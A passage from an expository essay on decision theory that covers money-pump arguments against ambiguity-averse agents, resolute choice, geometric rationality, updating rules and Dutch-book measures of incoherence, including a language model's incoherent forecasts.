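The agent must also rank all the options transitively, both before and after it learns something. Its preferences over final outcomes must stay fixed, and it must know all this about itself.

The argument depends most on Learning Elimination, the premise that once an agent has learned something, its preference between two options depends only on what they pay in the states it has not ruled out. Elga and Gustafsson illustrate this with a lottery in which somebody draws a number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number is 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and 18. The premise restricts preferences only after learning, so it does not assume expected utility. It is compatible with many rivals to expected utility, including Lara Buchak's version of risk-weighted utility.

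Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the bets against each. If they do not match, there are two possibilities:

- The agent likes the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H. Then its original preference for betting on H disappears whichever answer it gets.
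- The agent still prefers the bet on H. But after a mismatch, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. So it must now prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. Its original preference for betting against H disappears whichever answer it gets.

In both cases the agent prefers some option X to another option Y, but knows that it will like Y at least as much as X once it has the answer.

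To turn this into a money pump, Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent is sophisticated, that it always prefers an option to the same option with a penalty attached, and that some penalty is small enough not to overturn a given preference. The exploiter finds an agent that holds X with a small penalty and offers to withhold the answer if the agent accepts a second small penalty. The agent foresees that if it refuses, it will get the answer and then swap X for Y. It prefers X with both penalties to Y, so it accepts. It could have avoided the second penalty by refusing both the offer and the swap.

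This argument avoids one objection to backward induction, which is that it often requires an agent to trust its own future rationality even after it has done something irrational. Suppose it were rational to refuse the second penalty. The agent would then reach the later choice without having made a mistake, so it could expect to choose rationally there and take Y. But that would make refusing worse than accepting, so refusing is not rational.

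### The argument with a coin and an urn

Suppose a coin ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and an urn ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn independently from an urn is red. The agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it uses the maxmin rule. It values the coin ticket at $50 and the urn ticket at $40. It also values a ticket on tails at $50 and a ticket on black at $40, so it meets the premise about ambiguity.

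Let r be the chance of red. Heads and red match if both happen or neither does, which has a probability of

0.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5,

whatever r is. Given a match, the chance of heads is 0.5r/0.5 = r, and given a mismatch it is 1 − r. An agent that updates each distribution separately therefore ends up with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for heads whichever answer it gets. Statisticians call this dilation: the news replaces a precise probability with a range. The coin ticket's value falls to $40. The chance of red remains r after either answer, so the urn ticket is still worth $40.

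The agent starts with a coin ticket and a $1 debt to the exploiter, together worth $49. The exploiter offers to make no further offers if the agent pays another $1. Otherwise, it will reveal whether the coin and the urn match, then offer to take back the coin ticket and cancel the debt in exchange for an urn ticket. After the reveal, the coin ticket and debt would together be worth $39 and the urn ticket $40, so the agent would swap. Refusing to pay would therefore leave the agent with an urn ticket, which is worth $40 now, while paying leaves it with holdings worth $48. The agent pays, and is $1 worse off in every outcome than if it had refused both offers.

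The swap is not always a mistake. After a match the two tickets pay exactly the same, so the agent does well to swap and be rid of the debt. The trouble comes only after a mismatch. The best plan at the outset is to refuse to pay, swap on a match and keep the coin ticket on a mismatch. This is worth

0.5 × 100r + 0.5 × [100(1 − r) − 1] = $49.50

for every value of r. The sophisticated agent can see this plan but knows it would not follow it.

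A myopic or naive agent would refuse to pay, and would then swap the coin ticket for an urn ticket. This does not guarantee a loss, because the urn ticket pays more than the coin ticket in some outcomes, so Elga and Gustafsson use a different scheme to exploit these agents. The agent starts with an urn ticket and $1 in cash, together worth $41. The exploiter offers to exchange both for a coin ticket with a $1 debt, worth $49. The agent accepts, learns whether the coin and the urn match, and then trades the coin ticket and the debt for an urn ticket. It ends with an urn ticket, as it began, but without the $1.

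| Method | Scheme that charges $1 to avoid the news | Scheme that swaps the urn ticket away and back |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | refuses to pay, later swaps; no certain loss | swaps twice; loses $1 |
| Sophisticated | pays; loses $1 | refuses the first swap; no loss |
| Resolute | refuses to pay, keeps the coin ticket on a mismatch; no certain loss | swaps once, keeps the coin ticket on a mismatch; no certain loss |

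### What the exploiter needs and how much it can take

The exploiter must know how the agent values both tickets before and after the news, and which method of choice the agent uses, since each scheme fails against some methods. It must also be able to reveal whether the result of the coin toss and the contents of the urn match without revealing either one, since an agent that learned the coin had landed heads would have no reason to swap. The exploiter does not need to know the result of the toss or the contents of the urn itself.

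Controlling the news is harder. If somebody else is going to tell the agent anyway, paying the exploiter achieves nothing. If the agent can avoid hearing the news or give up the right to swap for free, it has no reason to pay. The agent must also believe that the exploiter will carry out the threat, even though cancelling the debt costs the exploiter $1 and, if the chance of red is really 0.5, earns nothing back on average. The exploiter can cut this cost to a cent by starting with a one-cent debt.

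The agent's ambiguity aversion limits the fee. If the chance of red lies between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, the news lowers the value of a $100 coin ticket by 100d dollars. The debt and the fee together must be less than this drop, which is $10 in the example and $0.10 if d is 0.001. The argument works however small the fee is, so it shows that an ambiguity-sensitive agent is exploitable, but not that it can lose much. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose far more. Gustafsson extends the dean's revised scheme so that a sophisticated agent pays over $1 million at the first offer, provided that adding the same small sum to every option leaves its preferences unchanged.

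Neither the coin scheme nor the urn scheme works against an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditional probability. The value such an agent now assigns to an option is the average of the values it would assign after each possible answer, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. So if it would like Y at least as much as X after either answer, it already likes Y at least as much as X. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their conclusion about irrationality needs a general result of this kind, just as the Dutch book argument needs its converse. Defending their conclusion also requires answering the usual objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

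### What earlier results assumed

Earlier authors reached similar conclusions from stronger assumptions, which left some ambiguity-sensitive agents untouched. Elga and Gustafsson review several of these results.

Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument concerns options that pay out lotteries with known probabilities, depending on an uncertain state. The agent ranks all such options, treats a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, never prefers a lottery with uniformly worse chances (stochastic dominance), and satisfies a form of continuity. If ambiguity aversion leads it to violate independence, and it uses a strong form of backward induction, it will sometimes make a series of choices whose result it initially considered worse than something it could have guaranteed. The *Editors note* published with the debate explains that Seidenfeld took this as a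 reason to give up complete preferences instead of independence, since Isaac Levi's theory of incomplete preferences avoids the problem. Gustafsson has a separate money pump against incomplete preferences, so giving up completeness protects the agent only if that argument fails.

Mark Machina showed in 1989, in a similar framework, that violating independence or related separability conditions can lead an agent to choose a dominated plan. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton (1993) worked without lotteries with known probabilities. They started from Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility and replaced the one that rules out ambiguity aversion with dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent still prefers its planned action when the time comes. They proved that the agent's beliefs must then be a single probability distribution, so an ambiguity-averse agent that satisfies the other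 axioms must be dynamically inconsistent. Some theorists reject one of those axioms, which says that the size of the prize does not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. Dynamic inconsistency also does not by itself imply a financial loss.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a numerical example in which a naive maxmin agent loses money. An urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can take a free ticket that pays $10 on black or yellow, which it values at $3.33. Or it can pay a small fee for a ticket that pays $10 on yellow and, if the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, lets it choose whether to have the $10 on black or on red. It plans to choose red, because it values $10 on red or yellow at $6.67, so it pays the fee. But once it learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance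 of black could be anything from one third to 1, and the chance of red anything from 0 to two thirds. It now values $10 on black at $3.33 and $10 on red at nothing, so it chooses black. It has paid for the same bet on black or yellow that it could have had for free, and it would have done so for any fee below $3.33.

A sophisticated agent foresees the change and takes the free ticket. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this agent avoids the dominated choice but becomes averse to information, since it would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. They compare the agent to a statistician who refuses to look at the data. Elga and Gustafsson's scheme charges for this refusal, so that the sophisticated agent makes a dominated choice too.

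Gustafsson has a scheme that exploits violations of independence even when the chances are known, so ambiguity is not essential. The risk-weighted agent considered earlier can illustrate it. Suppose the agent owns a lottery ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where a coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing. The exploiter announces that it will offer $1 million for the ticket if it reaches that round. The agent knows it would accept, because it prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. But the ticket now gives it a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which it values at $600,000, and accepting the offer would turn this into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it values at only $400,000. It will therefore pay up to $200,000 now to stop the exploiter from making the offer, even though it could refuse the offer when it came.

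Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), argue that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect, so an agent may reasonably reverse its ranking when one of the bets becomes more ambiguous. This is a fair reply to Epstein and Le Breton, who assume dynamic consistency, but not to Elga and Gustafsson, who derive the reversal from other premises and then show what the agent loses by it.

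### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative to expected utility, and Buchak (2013) uses it to defend risk-weighted utility against exploitation arguments. A resolute owner of the lottery ticket plans to turn down the $1 million and does so, so it has no reason to pay the exploiter to go away. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that an agent can depart from expected utility and still avoid dominated choices if it is dynamically consistent. The same paper describes psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. A resolute agent's plan includes steps that it will not want to carry out when they come, unlike a sophisticated agent's plan, which is credible because the agent will want to carry out each step.

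Gustafsson doubts that resolute choice is rational even if it is feasible. If the agent keeps the coin ticket after a mismatch, when it prefers the urn ticket, it acts against its own preference. The plan may have been better than the alternatives available when the agent made it, but those alternatives are gone. If adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so that it now wants to keep the coin ticket, it avoided exploitation only by abandoning the preferences being criticised. If adopting the plan made the agent unable to swap, it used an option that the original problem did not include, and an exploiter could make that option expensive. The agent might also care about following plans or about not being money-pumped, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because the opportunity to do better is a sunk cost by then.

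Much of this rests on Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Defenders of resolute choice reject this, so the dispute is over whether an earlier plan can give an agent a reason to act once circumstances have changed. Who is right matters less for judging exploitability, because an agent that reliably keeps to its plans will not pay, whether or not it ought to keep to them. An agent that only intends to keep to its plans is naive and will lose money to the scheme that swaps the urn ticket away and back.

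Resoluteness also has a drawback when no one is trying to exploit the agent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein return to the urn with 40 black balls. This time the agent can pay $3 for a $10 prize if the ball is yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent gets a free choice between a $10 bet on black and a $10 bet on red. The best plan is to pay and then choose red, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = $3.67. If the yellow prize cost $4, the best plan would be to decline it and choose black, which is worth $3.33. A resolute agent carries out whichever plan it made. Two resolute agents can therefore face the same bets with the same information and choose differently, one picking red because it paid $3 earlier and the other picking black. A defender could answer that the first agent picks red because the yellow prize hedged that bet, not because it paid $3. But by the time the agent chooses, it knows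 that it has not won that prize.

### Geometric rationality

In Scott Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality, an agent has a different motive for keeping to its policy, which is fairness among its parts. The theory treats an agent as a group of parts with different utility functions and ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the parts' expected utilities. If the parts have equal weight, this gives the same ranking as the product of those expected utilities.

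In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, count as a single agent deciding where to live. Suppose they have equal weight and the following utilities.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the choice is only between Atlanta and Boston, Boston has the higher product of utilities, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 compared with 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. They will move there if he gets it, and have to decide where to go if he does not. If they choose Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and Bob's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, for a product of 0.504. If they choose Boston, their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.92, for a product of 0.46. Atlanta is now the better policy, because Bob already does well in the likely case that they move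 to California. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence.

Suppose that Bob does not get the job, and an exploiter offers to move the couple to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they considered only the two remaining cities, they would accept. They would then have paid a penny for the policy "California if possible, otherwise Boston", which they could have chosen for free at the start. The geometrically rational couple refuses because they still count what Bob stood to gain in California, and so still prefer Atlanta.

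The refusal works, but it makes the couple's choice depend on a possibility that no longer exists. Another couple with the same tastes and options, but no history of job applications, would go to Boston. The choice also depends on when the couple chose their policy. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better policy only if the chance of California is above 25%, so if they had chosen when the chance was 20%, they would have settled on Boston. The theory therefore needs a way to fix the starting point from which an agent judges its policies. Bob, who gets neither the job nor the city he prefers, may also doubt that the earlier chance of moving to California compensates him.

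### Updating that remembers what the agent has ruled out

An agent could instead change how it updates, so that it still wants to follow its original plan after the news arrives. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) explains that when choices are sensitive to ambiguity, no updating rule can in general satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the requirement that outcomes the agent has ruled out not affect its later choices. A rule that always preserves the plan must therefore violate Learning Elimination or something close to it.

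Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's rules preserve the agent's plan by discarding distributions that would overturn it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply these rules to the agent that paid $3 for the yellow prize and planned to choose red. The agent drops every distribution that gave red an initial chance below one sixth. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it puts the chance of red between one third and two thirds, and is willing to choose red. If it had not paid, it would have kept all its distributions and put the chance of red between zero and two thirds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent draws different conclusions from the same evidence depending on what it was planning to do.

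Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that judge policies by their worst-case expected value over a set of distributions. When evidence arrives, the agent keeps the distributions and scales each one by the probability it gave to the evidence, without scaling the result back up to 1. A distribution that gave the evidence a 50% chance therefore has fifty times as much weight as one that gave it a 1% chance. With each distribution, the agent also stores the expected value its policy would have earned if the evidence had turned out otherwise. It then adds this stored value to the scaled expected value of each action under that distribution, and chooses the action with the best worst-case total.

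With the coin and urn tickets, suppose the agent has refused to pay the fee and has just learned of a mismatch. It had planned to swap after a match, which contributed 0.5 × 100r = 50r to its expected value, where r is the chance of red. The agent still counts this amount. Keeping the coin ticket and the debt now adds 0.5 × [100(1 − r) − 1] = 49.5 − 50r, for a total of $49.50 whatever r is. Swapping adds 50r, for a total of 100r, which could be as low as $40. The agent therefore keeps the coin ticket, as it originally planned, because the stored 50r preserves the hedge between the two answers, which ordinary updating would discard.

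This method removes the agent's reason to pay the exploiter, but the agent has to keep a record of ruled-out possibilities for every distribution in its set. That record depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise, so its updated state no longer depends only on the evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about Hanany and Klibanoff seems to apply here too. The method also commits the agent to its initial priorities, which is an advantage only if those were good.

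Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) keep both dynamic consistency and ordinary updating by restricting the sets of distributions an agent may use. The set must be rectangular, which means that combining any chances it allows for the news with any chances it allows after each possible answer always gives a distribution in the set. In the coin and urn example, the chance of heads could be 0.4 after a match and 0.4 after a mismatch, so a rectangular set must include a distribution in which heads has an overall chance of 0.4. The coin ticket is then worth $40 from the start, so there is no reversal to exploit. But the agent must treat a coin it knows to be fair as possibly biased, merely because it might be told whether the coin and the urn match. A set that is rectangular for one piece of news may not be rectangular for another, so an exploiter who can choose what to reveal may still find a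 reversal.

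## Measuring how much can be taken

Suppose a ticket on red and a ticket on black each pay $1 if they win. An agent that buys both for $0.60 each loses $0.20. If each ticket paid $1,000 and the prices rose in proportion, the agent would lose $200. With no limit on the stakes, an agent whose prices are wrong by a thousandth can lose as much as one whose prices are wrong by a half.

### Dividing the loss by an amount set aside

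In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed dividing the sure loss by the amount that one side must set aside to cover its bets. This normalised sure loss stays the same if the exploiter doubles every stake. The agent's score is the highest ratio the exploiter can achieve by choosing the bets and their relative sizes.

The amount to set aside for a single bet is the most that a party could lose on it. When the agent buys a $1 ticket for $0.60, it could lose $0.60 and the exploiter could lose $0.40. Dividing the agent's sure loss of $0.20 by the total it sets aside for the two tickets gives its rate of loss, 0.20/1.20, or 16.7%. Dividing the same $0.20 by the exploiter's total gives the rate of profit, 0.20/0.80, or 25%. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane add a neutral option, dividing by the stake. For a $1 ticket the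 stake is $1, the sum of what the two sides could lose.

They calculate these amounts separately for each bet, even when the bets offset one another. The most the agent could lose on the two tickets together is $0.20, which is also its sure loss, so dividing by that figure would give a rate of 100%. The same would be true of any other book on which the agent loses the same amount in every outcome.

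Schervish and colleagues list seven conditions for combining the separate amounts into a total. For example, the order of the bets must not matter, enlarging a bet must never reduce the total, and the total must never exceed the sum of the parts. The largest total that meets the conditions is the sum of the amounts, and the smallest is the biggest single amount. The two-ticket agent therefore loses 10% of the sum of its stakes, or 20% of its largest stake.

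Each denominator has defects. Suppose an agent pays more than $1 for a certain $1. The overpayment is both its sure loss and the most it could lose, so its rate of loss is 100% whether it overpays by a cent or by a dollar. The rate of profit can be infinite. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) gives the case of an agent that is certain of both a claim and its negation. It pays $1 for a $1 ticket on each, so the exploiter risks nothing on either bet. Dividing by stakes avoids both problems, but for gambles with several possible payoffs the result depends on the units used to describe the gamble.

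### When the measures disagree

A second agent pays $0.42 for a $1 ticket on each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It spends $1.26 and gets back $1. The table compares it with the two-ticket agent and with the roulette player described earlier, who spends $37 on all 37 numbers and gets back $36.

| Sure loss as a share of | Two tickets at $0.60 | Three tickets at $0.42 | Roulette player |
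|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's possible losses, added up | 16.7% | 20.6% | 2.7% |
| the exploiter's possible losses, added up | 25.0% | 14.9% | 0.08% |
| total stakes | 10.0% | 8.7% | 0.08% |
| the largest stake | 20.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |

The three-ticket agent has the higher rate of loss, but the two-ticket agent offers the higher rate of profit, because the buyer of a cheap ticket risks little and the seller risks a lot. The rate of loss measures how quickly an agent with a fixed budget would run out of money, while the rate of profit shows which agent an exploiter with limited capital would prefer. Dividing by total stakes and dividing by the largest stake also rank these two agents in opposite orders. The roulette player's figures differ by a factor of more than 30, although a real casino would set aside much less than the table assumes, because only one number can win.

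The choice of denominator also affects which bets the exploiter makes. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares two agents that price tickets on three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. One pays $0.50 for each ticket, and the other pays $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20. Both spend $1.50 on the full set and have a rate of loss of one third. Against the agent with equal prices, the exploiter's rate of profit is also one third. Against the other agent, the exploiter does better by selling only the two expensive tickets, which guarantees a profit of $0.30 on $0.70 set aside, a rate of 3/7. Selling the $0.20 ticket as well would add $0.20 to the guaranteed profit but require the exploiter to set aside another $0.80.

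The philosopher Julia Staffel objects to measures that leave errors out in this way. Suppose the two-ticket agent also pays $0.60 for a ticket on rain and $0.60 for a ticket on no rain. It has now made the same mistake twice, but its loss is still 10% of total stakes. If the second mistake were smaller than the first, the exploiter would ignore it, because including it would lower the ratio. Staffel prefers to limit each stake to $1 and measure the total loss, which is equivalent to dividing by the largest stake. On this measure, the second mistake raises the agent's score from $0.20 to $0.40.

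The broader criterion behind this choice, as De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, is to start from something valuable that coherent beliefs provide, such as protection from sure losses, and choose a measure on which beliefs closer to coherence provide more of it. A limit on each stake suits that purpose because it counts every error. But it also gives a high score to an agent that makes thousands of tiny errors, each hardly worth exploiting. The loss per dollar of total stakes seems more informative about how attractive a target the agent is.

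Staffel's original version allowed only stakes of exactly $1 on either side of a bet, or no bet. De Bona and Finger prove that this version does not detect some incoherent agents. For example, suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 4. The agent prices tickets on "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" at $0.41 each, and a ticket on "1, 2 or 3" at $0.60. The first three tickets together always pay twice as much as the fourth, so the exploiter can sell one of each and buy two of the fourth, for a profit of $0.03. But no book with equal stakes guarantees a profit. Allowing any stake up to $1 solves the problem, since the exploiter can sell half of each of the first three tickets and buy one of the fourth, for a profit of $0.015.

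### Agents that quote two prices

The measures of Schervish and colleagues also cover agents with separate buying and selling prices, provided that the exploiter sells to the agent only at the agent's buying price and buys from it only at the agent's selling price. The maxmin agent, which buys red or black tickets at $0.40 and sells them at $0.60, scores zero on every measure, because some probability distribution gives each ticket an expected value between its two prices.

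The ambiguity-seeking agent buys a red ticket at $0.60 and sells one at $0.40, so an exploiter can sell it a ticket and buy one back for a profit of $0.20. In general, if an agent's buying price exceeds its selling price for the same $1 ticket by d, it loses d. It could lose its buying price on the purchase and $1 minus its selling price on the sale, which add up to 1 + d. Dividing d by this total gives a rate of loss of d/(1 + d), which is one sixth here.

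Schervish and colleagues use this formula to assess a common statistical practice. A statistician takes one measurement to decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses the most powerful test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this test is the best choice only for somebody whose prior probability that the quantity is 0 has a particular value. That value is 0.7586 if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.6676 if it has a standard deviation of 2. But the prior should not depend on the instrument's precision, which is no evidence about the quantity being measured. If the statistician's preferences between tests count as bets, the difference of 0.091 between the two priors gives a maximum rate of loss of 0.091/1.091, or 8.3%, from combining two such bets.

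All these scores assume that the agent judges each bet separately, so they can overstate the exploitability of an agent that evaluates its whole position. The schemes that use news can still exploit a maxmin agent that scores zero.

### The largest guaranteed profit as a linear program

When there are many tickets, the exploiter can find the best book by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a version that limits total stakes to one.

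Let pᵢ be the agent's price, for buying or selling, of a $1 ticket on event Eᵢ. List the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if Eᵢ happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The exploiter chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, which is positive if it buys the ticket from the agent and negative if it sells. It then solves:

maximise t
subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j,
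and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The left side of the first constraint is the exploiter's profit in outcome j, so t is a profit the exploiter is sure to make. Writing each bᵢ as a nonnegative amount bought minus a nonnegative amount sold keeps the second constraint linear. The maximum, ℓ(p), is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes.

This maximum also equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent prices, if distance means the largest gap on any one event. Any probability distribution π over the outcomes gives coherent prices qᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ, and

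ℓ(p) = min over π of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

Half of the proof is direct. Suppose some coherent prices q differ from p by at most ε on every event. Under the distribution that produces q, the exploiter's expected profit is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most ε · Σᵢ |bᵢ|, and therefore at most ε because Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit, so ℓ(p) is at most ε.

The other half shows that the exploiter can achieve this limit. Its lowest profit in any outcome equals its lowest expected profit under any distribution, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. Therefore

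ℓ(p) = max over b of min over π of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

This expression is linear in each of b and π when the other is fixed, and both range over closed, bounded and convex sets, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum by the minimax theorem. For a fixed π, the exploiter does best to put its whole stake on the event with the largest gap, buying if the agent's price is too low and selling if it is too high. This earns exactly the largest gap, which completes the proof.

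Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. The exploiter buys a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.2611 and sells a third of a $1 ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of $0.0111 in every outcome. No book on these three events does better, because making the prices coherent means closing the 0.0334 gap by changing three numbers, so at least one must change by 0.0111 or more.

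The theorem also limits the loss from rounding. If an agent rounds coherent prices to the nearest cent, no price is off by more than half a cent, so the agent can lose at most half a cent per dollar of total stakes, however many tickets it prices. If the limit applies to each stake separately instead, De Bona and Finger show that the maximum loss is the smallest possible sum of the gaps between the agent's prices and coherent ones, so rounding errors can add up. They also show that the rate of loss measures proportional changes. For an agent that quotes only buying prices for tickets, it is the smallest percentage cut to all the prices that makes them coherent. For example, cutting the three-ticket agent's prices by 20.6% reduces each from $0.42 to a third of a dollar.

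Their results extend to agents with separate buying and selling prices. The gap for an event is then how far its probability falls below the agent's buying price or rises above the agent's selling price, and it is zero if the probability lies between the two.

The score depends on which events somebody asks about, and adding events can raise it but never lower it. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Because the number of outcomes can double with each added event, the program can become too large to solve in practice.

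### Losses from changing beliefs

To measure losses from a change of belief, De Bona and Staffel treat an agent's plan for updating as an additional price. If the agent plans to be 40% confident in A after learning B, they count this as a price of $0.40 for a $1 bet on A that is called off if B is false.

In one example, the agent gives a probability of 0.4 to "A and B" and 0.4 to "B without A". By the usual rule of conditional probability, it should plan to give A a probability of 0.5 if it learns B, but it plans to give A 0.4. The exploiter sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for $0.40, and a ticket that pays $0.40 if B is false for $0.08. If B is false, the agent gets back $0.40 of the $0.48 it spent, so it loses $0.08. If B is true, the exploiter buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent for $0.40. The payouts on the two $1 tickets then cancel, and the agent again loses $0.08.

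An agent that is already incoherent can lose money whatever it plans, but some plans increase the loss. Suppose the agent keeps the same two probabilities of 0.4 but gives B a probability of 0.9 and not-B 0.1. With each stake limited to $1, it can already lose $0.10. The maximum loss stays at $0.10 if the agent plans to give A any probability between 4/9 and 5/9 after learning B, but rises to $0.23 if it plans to give A 0.3. De Bona and Staffel prove that there is always a plan that does not increase the loss.

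*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss as a share of the agent's wealth. It compares the agent's current prediction, P, with its expected future prediction, Q. Q is the average of the predictions the agent would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by the current probability of that news. The total variation distance D between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The largest share of the agent's wealth that an exploiter can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D).

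For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and that a weather forecast is equally likely to change this to 70% or 30%. Its expected future prediction is 50%, so D is 0.1. The exploiter makes three trades:

1. It sells the agent a $1 ticket on rain for $0.60.
2. For $0.50, it buys the agent's promise to pay, after the forecast, whatever the agent then thinks a rain ticket is worth.
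3. After the forecast, it buys a rain ticket from the agent at that price.

The payments for the promise and the last ticket cancel, as do the payouts on the two tickets, so the agent loses $0.10 in every case.

Reason and colleagues limit the size of these trades by requiring that the agent's wealth always cover the most it might owe on contracts it has sold, without counting any contracts it holds. If the agent starts with $1 and the exploiter multiplies each trade by a, the agent has 1 − 0.1a dollars left and may owe a dollars. So a can be at most 1/1.1, and the agent loses at most 0.1/1.1 dollars, or about 9.1% of its wealth.

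No other book can take more than D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. Let L be the sure loss as a share of wealth, and f the net payoff of the agent's contracts on the weather before the news arrives. The agent paid for f according to P but expects its later prices to follow Q, so L is at most the difference between f's expected values under P and Q. This difference is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest values of f. The rule about covering debts limits that gap to 1 − L. Therefore L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D). An agent that can trade on credit could lose more.

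Reason and colleagues also tested whether this kind of incoherence harms decisions when there is no exploiter. They used eight approximate machine learning models to choose which data to collect next, with two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. Here, the two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. Greater incoherence distorted the choice between options more, but it did not predict how much harm a disagreement did. The harm depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement did more than eight times as much harm with one as with the other.

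An example in Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* leads to a similar conclusion. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of heads but gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. An exploiter can take $0.30 per dollar of total stakes from him. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his 0.2 for heads, he takes the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average given the coin's true bias. If he moves to 0.5, he takes the first, which is worth only 3.8. He would do better to keep his probability for heads and raise the one for tails to 0.8, which would protect him from Dutch books just as well and improve his decisions.

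### Overreaction and underreaction

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, consider an exploiter with fewer opportunities. The exploiter shares the agent's prior beliefs and knows how the agent updates, but cannot see the agent's news. It makes its offer only after the news arrives, and the agent may choose one of the options or decline. The paper measures the agent's expected loss, calculated before the news arrives, so the agent may sometimes win.

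An agent overreacts to news if it moves its belief past the one Bayes' rule recommends, and underreacts if it moves towards that belief but stops short. Suppose an agent initially thinks a ball is equally likely to be red or black. It is then equally likely to receive good news, which justifies a 60% belief in red, or bad news, which justifies 40%. An overreacting agent moves to 80% or 20%. The exploiter offers to sell it a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the ball is red. The agent declines after bad news but buys after good news, when the ticket is worth only $0.60. It therefore overpays by $0.10 half the time, for an expected loss of $0.05.

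An underreacting agent moves only to 55% or 45%. To make it overpay after bad news, the exploiter must charge between $0.40 and $0.45 for a red ticket. But the agent also buys at that price after good news, when the ticket is worth $0.60. The ticket is worth $0.50 on average, so the agent gains on average. More generally, if an underreacting agent mistakenly accepts an option after some news, that option must also look attractive under its prior beliefs, and its gains after other news at least make up for the loss. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend this to menus of any size and prove that an underreacting agent can never expect to do worse than if it refused every offer.

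By the theorem, an exploiter can make the overreacting agent's expected loss as large as it likes, but only by multiplying the stakes. The loss per dollar staked can be tiny. If the agent's belief in red moved to 61% instead of 80%, it would pay at most $0.61 for the ticket, and its expected loss would be at most half a cent. The result also requires a limit on what the news could have been. If some stronger news could have justified a 90% belief in red, an agent that received it would also buy the $0.70 ticket, and would expect to profit.

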